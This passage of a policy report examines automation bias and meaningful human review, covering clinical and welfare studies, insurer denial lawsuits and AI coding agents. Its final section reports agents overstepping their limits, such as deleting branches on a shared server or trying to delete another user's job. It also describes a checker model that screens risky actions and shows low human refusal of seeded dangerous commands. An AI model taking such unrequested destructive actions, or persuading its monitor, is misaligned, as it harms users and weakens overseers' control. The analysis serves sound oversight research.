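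The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their own estimates moved towards its predictions, but not in the way that would have made best use of them. In a simplified form of the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist combines the two sources like this:

*final odds of disease = her own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not, given what the radiologist already knows. The weight *w* that the radiologist gives this evidence should be 1. In this model, automation bias means a weight above 1, and *automation neglect* means a weight below 1.

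Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's evidence has a strength of 6, she should multiply her odds by 6, which gives 6 to 4, or a 60 per cent chance. If she gives that evidence a weight of only one half, she multiplies her odds by the square root of 6, about 2.4, and arrives at 38 per cent.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although the two were often related because both came from the same image. If the AI's estimate is based on a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, it might add evidence with a strength of only 1.5, and the right estimate would be 27 per cent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice could therefore give the AI too much weight in this case, even though she gives it too little in general.

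This helps reconcile the study with the mammography experiment. Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice, while Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy across cases where a real AI system was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In the second study, AI advice made radiologists more accurate when the system was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced that of radiologists who were confident. People can follow bad advice in some cases and reject good advice in others, so a single rate of agreement is a poor measure of their judgement.

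Doctors also seem to get less from language models than the models could offer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial with 50 doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that doctors with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 74, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The scores do not show whether the doctors rejected the model's good answers or never obtained them.

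### Officials and stereotypes

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public-sector decisions. Participants assessed teachers after receiving a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert.

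In a second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. They call this *selective adherence*. A later study with civil servants again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either.

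Their test defines automation bias as trusting the same advice more from a machine than from a person, so someone who accepted everything from both would pass. That definition suits a psychologist studying whether people treat machines differently, but it matters less to a claimant whose official did not read the file.

Selective adherence would be hard to detect from an office's overall figures. Suppose officials reject 20 per cent of wrong refusals for majority claimants but only 5 per cent for minority claimants, who are the most exposed to prejudice. If nine claimants in ten belong to the majority, the combined rate is 18.5 per cent, close to the 20 per cent it would be if minority claimants were treated the same as the majority.

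Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line officials who used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. The interviews are useful evidence of how officials see their work, but weaker evidence of what they do. The pilots who shut down an engine, for example, described a more careful approach than the one they had followed.

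### Is the pair better than either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. They compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 worse.

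*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats this kind of comparison using AI agents that find new studies, extract the results and update the analysis with little human involvement. It estimates the shortfall at 0.35. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

People can do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. If a doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases, an AI in 85 per cent and the two together in 78 per cent, the doctor has improved by eight percentage points, but the pair is seven points worse than the AI.

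The pattern behind the average also counts against the idea that people usually defer to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the human was better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. If people simply followed the AI, the combination would always match the AI's score, so it would lose nothing when the AI was better and do much worse than the human alone when the human was better.

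People can still defer to the AI in particular situations even when an average over many tasks doesn't show it. The average may also reflect how researchers choose their tasks, since an experiment needs cases in which participants could plausibly disagree with the AI. A caseworker with a long queue of similar files may have far fewer such cases.

### What makes people rely on a system more

People are more likely to miss a system's errors when it is usually right, because they see fewer failures that would give them a reason to keep checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

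A more accurate system can produce fewer wrong decisions overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and reviewers catch six of those errors, so four wrong decisions get through. Another is wrong in one case out of 100, but reviewers catch only one error in ten. Fewer than one wrong decision per 100 cases then gets through, but reviewers correct only one case in 1,000. The public is better off with the second system, although its human review is close to a formality.

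**Time and difficulty.** In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. Some of this was reasonable, since they had less evidence of their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same tendency in medicine, where users defer more when an output is harder to verify independently.

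Workload combines both problems, because an official with too many cases cannot do a check that would be easy if she had time. In the flight simulator experiment, students with the aid found the task as difficult as those without it, and their joystick control was no better. An office that expects software to free its staff for careful checking may therefore find that they have less attention to spare than it assumed.

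Expertise gives people an independent basis for disagreeing with advice. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than junior radiologists did, and people who did well in the aircraft practice rounds changed their answers less. But experts are also more prone to reject good advice.

A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to trust it. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with it. Those with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest scores, though few participants scored near the top of the scale. The doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

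Explaining an AI's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of 35 studies in *AI and Society*, which links misplaced trust to explanations that are too simple or too demanding. This matters for the American rule that exempts medical software if it shows clinicians the basis for its advice. Seeing that basis gives clinicians a way to find errors, but it may also persuade them that wrong advice is correct.

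### From the laboratory to daily work

The experiments differ in how often the advice was wrong and what they compared it with, which affects how well their results apply elsewhere:

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 12 events in 100, including six with no alert | Students with no aid |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the 40 test images | The same radiologists with right advice |
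| Horowitz and Kahn | About half the time | Each person's own first answer |
| ChatGPT trial in Pakistan | 3 cases in 6 | Doctors with right advice |
| Agarwal and colleagues | As often as a real AI system erred | Radiologists without AI |

Errors may be much rarer in a working system than in most of these studies. A participant who sees several bad suggestions within an hour may be more likely to become suspicious than a reviewer who sees one every two weeks. If people are less vigilant when errors are rare, as the research on accuracy suggests, the experiments could understate how often a routine reviewer follows a bad suggestion. They would still overstate the total number of mistakes reviewers make, because they include far more bad suggestions.

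Other differences may lead experiments to overstate automation bias. Students in a simulator lose nothing by pressing the wrong button, while a real pilot or doctor has strong reasons to be careful. Clinicians normally know the patient's history and can ask a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in medicine have used written cases. A doctor who is talking to a patient may notice something that a written case leaves out.

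Experiments also tend to leave out the consequences of rejecting a recommendation. Participants can usually do so with a click, and no manager asks them why. If they show little automation bias under these conditions, that does not establish that they would reject the same recommendation at work, where they might have to defend the decision and fall behind on other cases.

Medical records provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

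The clinicians therefore caught about three-quarters of these errors, a much larger share than the radiologists caught of the planted errors. Unlike many reviewers, the clinicians could check the tracing itself, which doctors learn to read. An official who sees a fraud score without the underlying records has nothing comparable to check.

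## Telling real review from a rubber stamp

Clinicians could catch a computer's mistakes about heart rhythm because they had the tracing in front of them. Access to such evidence is one of five conditions for *meaningful review*, in which a person has what she needs to reach a different result and uses it. An inspector can check all five from an office's screens, logs and staff records, without guessing what the reviewer was thinking.

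### Five conditions an inspector can check

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Information beyond the recommendation | Whether the reviewer's screen gives her the underlying records, and how often she opens them |
| Time | How many cases she handles a day, and the interval between one decision and the next |
| Competence | Her qualifications and training, and how she does on cases with known answers |
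| Authority | Whether the software and the office's rules let her change the result |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Her targets, pay and appraisals, and how much extra work an override creates |

In its paper on human oversight, the EDPS starts from a similar list of four conditions, taken from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risks to the people affected. The EDPS also expects employers to provide enough time and training. A reviewer's intentions are difficult to inspect, but an employer's targets are easier to check because they are usually in writing.

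Poland's employment offices fell short on most of these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but an inspector who read only the official procedure would have missed most of the obstacles to using it. According to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system, and the way it presented its results made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

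From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS believes they had the power and understanding to do so, at least in theory. But their targets were based on how many notices they issued, and many processed them without a proper review.

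A penalty for disagreeing can also be informal. The EDPS points out that reviewers may hesitate to overrule the system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. An official can blame the software if she approves a mistaken refusal, but not if she overturns a correct one.

Employers can influence reviewers without threatening them. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) studied how 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, in research for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, some from a system without that feature, and some received none. The EDPS reports that participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. An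 inspector should therefore look at what an employer rewards as well as what it punishes.

A reviewer can meet all five conditions and still sign everything unread, so an office also needs to measure how many errors she catches.

### Why agreement rates mislead

The easiest measure of human review is how often reviewers agree with the software. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS comments that this figure may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was. The rate alone is poor evidence for either view.

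Suppose the welfare office's software makes 10,000 recommendations, and 400 of them are wrong. A hasty reviewer catches 25 per cent of the errors, and a careful reviewer catches 75 per cent. Both wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct recommendations. A third reviewer rejects every 25th recommendation without reading any, to appear to be reviewing them.

| | No review | Hasty | Careful | Every 25th |
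|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 100 | 300 | 16 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | 96 | 96 | 384 |
| Errors remaining | 400 | 396 | 196 | 768 |
| Agreement with the software | 100% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

The hasty and careful reviewers' agreement rates differ by only two percentage points, but the careful reviewer leaves about half as many errors. The hasty reviewer hardly improves on having no review, because she introduces almost as many mistakes as she removes. The third reviewer has the same agreement rate as the careful one but leaves nearly four times as many errors. A regulator that required a minimum override rate could therefore reward her.

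The agreement rate also depends on how accurate the software is. If an update reduced the number of wrong recommendations to 100, the careful reviewer would catch 75 of them and wrongly overturn 99 correct ones. Her agreement rate would rise to 98.3 per cent, higher than the hasty reviewer's rate with the old software, although she is working exactly as before.

These totals count both kinds of mistake equally. If every recommendation is a refusal, missing an error denies someone a benefit she is entitled to, while overturning a correct refusal pays someone who is not entitled. An office that considers the first mistake much worse would value the hasty reviewer's work more than these totals suggest, though it would still much prefer the careful reviewer's.

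### Seeded test cases

The office can fill in most of that table only if it knows which recommendations are wrong, and if it knew that, it would not need a reviewer. But it can add some errors of its own. A *seeded test case* is a case with a recommendation the office knows is wrong, slipped into a reviewer's normal work to see whether she catches it.

Out of 100 seeded cases, the hasty reviewer would catch about 25 and the careful reviewer about 75. In 19 tests out of 20, luck would shift each score by no more than about nine cases, so the office could easily tell the two apart. A test with only ten seeded cases would be less reliable, because the hasty reviewer would have about an 8 per cent chance of catching five or more.

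Airports test baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the technique for people who oversee automated decisions, because they tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare. The EDPS does not say how much the technique improves detection. Even without an effect on vigilance, it would measure how well people detect errors.

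Seeding is harder with benefit claims than with suitcases. A reviewer has to be able to find the planted error from the file, as with an income record that has the wrong date of birth, and it should be about as hard to spot as a real error. If planted errors are easier to spot, the score will overstate how many real errors the reviewer catches. The office also has to keep test letters from reaching anyone. It could use altered copies of old files, but a diligent official who telephoned the claimant would discover the test.

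The test should include cases where the recommendation is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 out of 100. It can also include claims where the software failed to flag a higher entitlement, to measure omission errors, which don't show up in an override rate.

The main drawback of careful review is the time it takes. At 20 seconds a case, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's targets, 10,000 cases take about 56 hours. At five minutes a case, they take about 833. If that is the difference between the hasty and careful reviewers, the extra 778 hours prevent 200 errors, or just under four hours per error. That seems worthwhile if each error would deprive a family of its income, but less so if it would deprive someone of a €20 refund. The 100 seeded cases would add a little over eight hours, or 1 per cent, to the careful reviewer's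 time.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-documented example of very fast review comes from American health insurance. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, rejected certain claims on medical grounds. The process, known as PxDx, worked like this:

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures that it accepted for particular illnesses.
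2. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged any procedure that did not match the diagnosis.
3. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, signed the denials in batches.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 denials.

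Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 80 full-time doctors.

The doctors were qualified, and they signed the denials themselves, so on paper Cigna had competent reviewers with authority. But former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

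Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

Company documents suggest that closer review was unattractive because of its cost. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay cheaper claims. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A proper review of each claim would have cost more than that.

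A fast denial can be correct. If a policy covers a test for only five conditions and the claim lists a sixth, a doctor can see the mismatch at a glance. But the test may still have been necessary. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test itself had confirmed one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the medical record and found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

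### Laws that require a clinician to decide

According to ProPublica, many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it for medical reasons. California's Health and Safety Code says that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. Maryland requires doctors who assess claims under employers' group plans to be objective and flexible. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director would have difficulty complying if she was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

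California's rule specifies who may decide to refuse a request but sets no minimum time for reviewing it. Cigna relied on this when its customers sued, arguing that PxDx complied because Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, approved or denied the claims.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The customers' insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine whether care was necessary. Cigna's reading would have let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button", and the court held that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan. On the California statute, it added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. In effect, the rule about reviewers' qualifications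 also became a rule about how much time they spend.

The court ruled at an early stage, when it had to assume that the customers' allegations were true. It also dismissed part of the case because the customers had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment for the treatments. Three of the six also could not show that PxDx had processed their claims, since Cigna had evidence that it had not.

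In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That has little bearing on whether the doctors reviewed anything, because people can rubber-stamp the output of a simple list as easily as that of a neural network.

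The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were questioning its staff jointly with lawyers from a similar case in Connecticut. The parties asked the court to give the customers until 29 October to request permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

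### UnitedHealth and the 1 per cent target

A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle. His insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

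The industry critic Wendell Potter (2026) describes a penalty for disagreeing with an algorithm in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. He writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, staff could offset one patient's longer stay with another's shorter one, but they would still have little room to conclude that the algorithm's projections were generally too short.

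UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The surviving claims rest on its policy documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make them. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company must disclose:

- whether it designed nH Predict to supplant physicians' decisions
- how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations about care, back to November 2017
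- what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool

The company can withhold the source code and underlying data. The order is a sensible guide to which evidence matters in a dispute over rubber-stamping, because a reviewer's incentives can reveal more than the model's code. The order does not establish that UnitedHealth did anything wrong. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class action status and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 2027.

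The complaint is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. It alleges that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials.

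Appeals are more informative when more people make them. Potter reports that private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals, so insurers reversed at least 9.6 per cent of the denials. The share that should have been reversed is higher, since some patients with a good case will not have appealed. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. When so few people appeal, an insurer that relies on appeals to correct hasty review will leave most of its errors in place.

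### What helps reviewers catch more errors

Researchers have tested some ways to improve review, but few of the results include how much time the method takes. The example of 10,000 recommendations gives a rough idea of how long each method might take.

**Judging first** means that the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the software's. The EDPS notes that some radiologists already work this way and that it can reduce automation bias. The low rate of bad decisions in the aircraft experiment is consistent with this. An auditor can also use the recorded answers to see how often the reviewer drops a correct answer after seeing the software's.

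The drawback is that she has to do the whole job herself. If working out a claim from scratch takes 15 minutes and checking a recommendation takes five, judging first would raise the total from 833 hours to 2,500. An office could instead use this method for a random tenth of cases, which would add only about 167 hours.

The EDPS suggests prompting officials with "awareness checkpoints", such as a short question about the case or a simulated fault. A 30-second question would add 83 hours if asked in every case, or about four hours if asked in one case in 20. The EDPS gives no figures for how well these prompts work. Officials would probably answer a question like "Have you checked the file?" automatically, whereas asking for the claimant's latest monthly income would at least make them open the payslip.

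**Explanations** can make human review worse. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found explanations most useful when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get the answer right.

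Simple explanations seem to help in one study and do harm in the other, possibly because some are easy to check and others are only easy to believe. An official who reads "refused because the March payslip shows €2,400" can check the payslip. If she reads "refused because income is inconsistent with the claim", she has a reason to agree but doesn't know which document to check.

The EDPS cites research showing that people are less prone to automation bias if they see examples of the system's mistakes during training. This takes little effort, since an office can reuse errors it has already found. An eight-hour day of training for six reviewers would take 48 staff hours.

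**A second reviewer.** The EDPS describes two versions of this. In one, the second person checks the first person's decision. In the other, both assess the case without seeing each other's answers, which prevents the second from simply deferring to the first. Even then, the benefit depends on what happens when they disagree. With two careful reviewers who make their mistakes independently, the results would be:

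| Arrangement | Errors remaining | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 196 | 833 |
| Two, and either can overturn the software | 216 | 1,667 |
| Two, and both must agree to overturn it | 176 | 1,667 |
| Two, and a senior official settles every case in which either objects | 25 | 1,950 |

The second arrangement is worse than having one reviewer, because two people overturn twice as many correct recommendations. The last is much better, but it assumes the senior official spends half an hour on each of 566 cases and always decides correctly. It also assumes the reviewers don't overlook the same difficult errors. Two colleagues with the same training and screen would probably overlook the same ones, and two-person crews in the flight simulator did no better than people working alone.

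**Limits on caseload** protect the time that every other remedy needs. The EDPS cites a 2017 study by Cummings, which found that time pressure can make automation bias worse. At five minutes a case, an official can review 96 cases in an eight-hour day with no breaks. An office that receives 10,000 cases a month would need at least five full-time reviewers, and in practice six. If it had only three and enforced the limit, it would fall behind by more than 4,000 cases a month, and claimants would wait longer.

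The office could instead let most recommendations take effect and review a sample afterwards. Checking 500 cases carefully would take only 42 hours, but the sample would contain about 20 of the 400 errors, and the reviewer would catch about 15 of those. The office could learn that its software is wrong about 4 per cent of the time, but nobody would have looked at the other 380 or so incorrect decisions. The EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by the time of the review, and that sampling does not protect people outside the sample.

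## AI agents that move between advising and acting

A welfare office has to reorganise its work before it can send letters unsigned, but a user can switch an AI agent from advising to acting in a second.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions instead, and most go ahead without a person's approval. The user switches between the two modes with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code but returns to approving each step when the agent reviews other teams' work. In this report's terms, the same product is autonomous execution in auto mode and decision support when the user approves each step.

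Agents that switch between advising and acting fit poorly with rules that classify a product before anyone uses it, as the EU AI Act and American device law do. The maker does not know which mode a customer will choose at a given time, and it can change the default for everyone. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the customer had set a different default.

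### A refund agent in four steps

Suppose an online shop in the EU gives a customer-service agent more and more to do:

1. **Suggest.** The agent reads a complaint and recommends a refund. An employee decides and makes the payment.
2. **Prepare.** The agent fills in the refund, and an employee pays it with one click.
3. **Pay.** The agent pays refunds of up to €200 by itself and sends larger ones to an employee.
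4. **Close.** The agent also closes accounts that it classifies as fraudulent.

Under the GDPR, the employee's involvement may stop counting as early as the prepare step if she clicks without reading. Her involvement certainly ends when the agent pays by itself. But the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions only when they have a legal or similarly significant effect, and receiving €60 for a broken kettle hardly harms anyone. Refusals are more likely to cause legal problems. If the agent sends every request it would not pay to an employee who reviews it properly, software alone does not refuse any customer. If the agent rejects requests itself, a customer could argue that it denied her a legal right. The shop would reply that she still has the right and that the sum is small, and it is not clear who would win.

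Closing an account leaves little doubt, because data protection regulators list cancelling a contract as a legal effect. The shop would then need an exception, such as the customer's explicit consent.

Material influence matters only for uses on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, which does not include shop refunds. The shop's agent therefore stays outside the high-risk rules even when it closes accounts. If a welfare office used the same agent for emergency grants, the agent would have a material influence from the suggest step, because it would recommend outcomes in individual cases. The later steps would not change its classification under the Act.

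The financial rules on discretion cover investments, but the idea also fits refunds. The agent has no discretion while an employee confirms each payment, and gains it when it pays refunds without that confirmation. It still has discretion under the €200 limit, just as an investment manager does when a client caps her losses. But if the shop tells the agent to refund the full price of any unopened item returned within 14 days, the agent is only carrying out an order, however many refunds it pays.

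| Step | Solely automated decision | Material influence, if a welfare office used the agent | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | No, if an employee really decides | Yes | No |
| Prepare | Probably not, as the effect is small | Yes | No |
| Pay | Probably not, as the effect is small | Yes | Yes |
| Close | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent can fall into several rows within the same hour, so a single label for the product would be wrong for much of what it does. For example, it might pay a €60 refund, prepare a €250 refund for a person to approve with a click, and only suggest a reply to a customer who threatens to sue.

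Some rules avoid the problem by restricting the act itself. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) notes that British payment firms must give customers 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain why, with some exceptions. That rule would apply whether an employee or an AI agent made the decision.

### Approving a plan and approving each step

Suppose the shop has 40 unanswered complaints. The agent proposes to read them, refund the customers whom the returns policy covers, and write to the others. The manager approves this plan, but she has not approved the outcome of each complaint, because the agent still has to work out whether the policy covers it.

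A loosely worded request leaves the same gap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

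The person who approves a step often learns about it from the agent. An employee at the shop might read, "Vase arrived broken, photo attached, refund €180." The summary could be accurate and still omit that this is the customer's fourth broken vase this year. The employee could find this in the order history, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to look. A credit score comes from a separate system, whereas this agent gathers the evidence, recommends the action and describes both.

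Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the AI model that checks actions in auto mode, so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision. A human approver, however, usually reads those explanations.

Even an exact description of what an agent is about to do may not help the user much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, people had approved requests that gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

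### How often people approve requests

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93 per cent. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of plans. Most individual requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading them.

Anthropic also ran what amounts to a test with seeded cases. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. The automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Requiring both the checker and the tester to approve would have stopped only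 six more commands than the checker alone.

Anthropic published these results to justify its new default, and the testers had less to lose than a real developer because they were not working on their own projects. The checker also makes mistakes, and an earlier version missed 17 per cent of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

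Surveys suggest that about half of users or fewer review permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*. About 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected.

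*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully checked the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Checking the code is not enough, because an action can do damage that never appears there, such as sending a password to an outside server.

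Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved requests without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review their requests less closely.

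People use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

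Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions (being "in the loop") to monitoring them (being "on the loop"). That is plausible, but people mostly seem to interrupt to keep the work on track. The most common reason was to supply missing technical details or corrections. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. Frequent interruptions therefore do not show that users would stop a dangerous action in time.

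The same study by Anthropic also looked beyond programming, at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for the most complex. An AI model made these classifications, and it had no access to reviews that took place elsewhere in a customer's system.

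Nearly half of those actions were still in software engineering, and most of the other evidence comes from programmers. An employee who handles refunds all day may behave differently, particularly if she has a target number to complete.

### Scales of agent autonomy

Engineers' older scales describe how a person and a computer share a single decision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the user's role over a whole task:

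| Level | User's role | How the work is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval |
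| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only watch and switch it off |

The scale adds planning and communication, which matter little when software produces one score but matter a lot when an agent works for hours. It also allows the user to be another AI agent.

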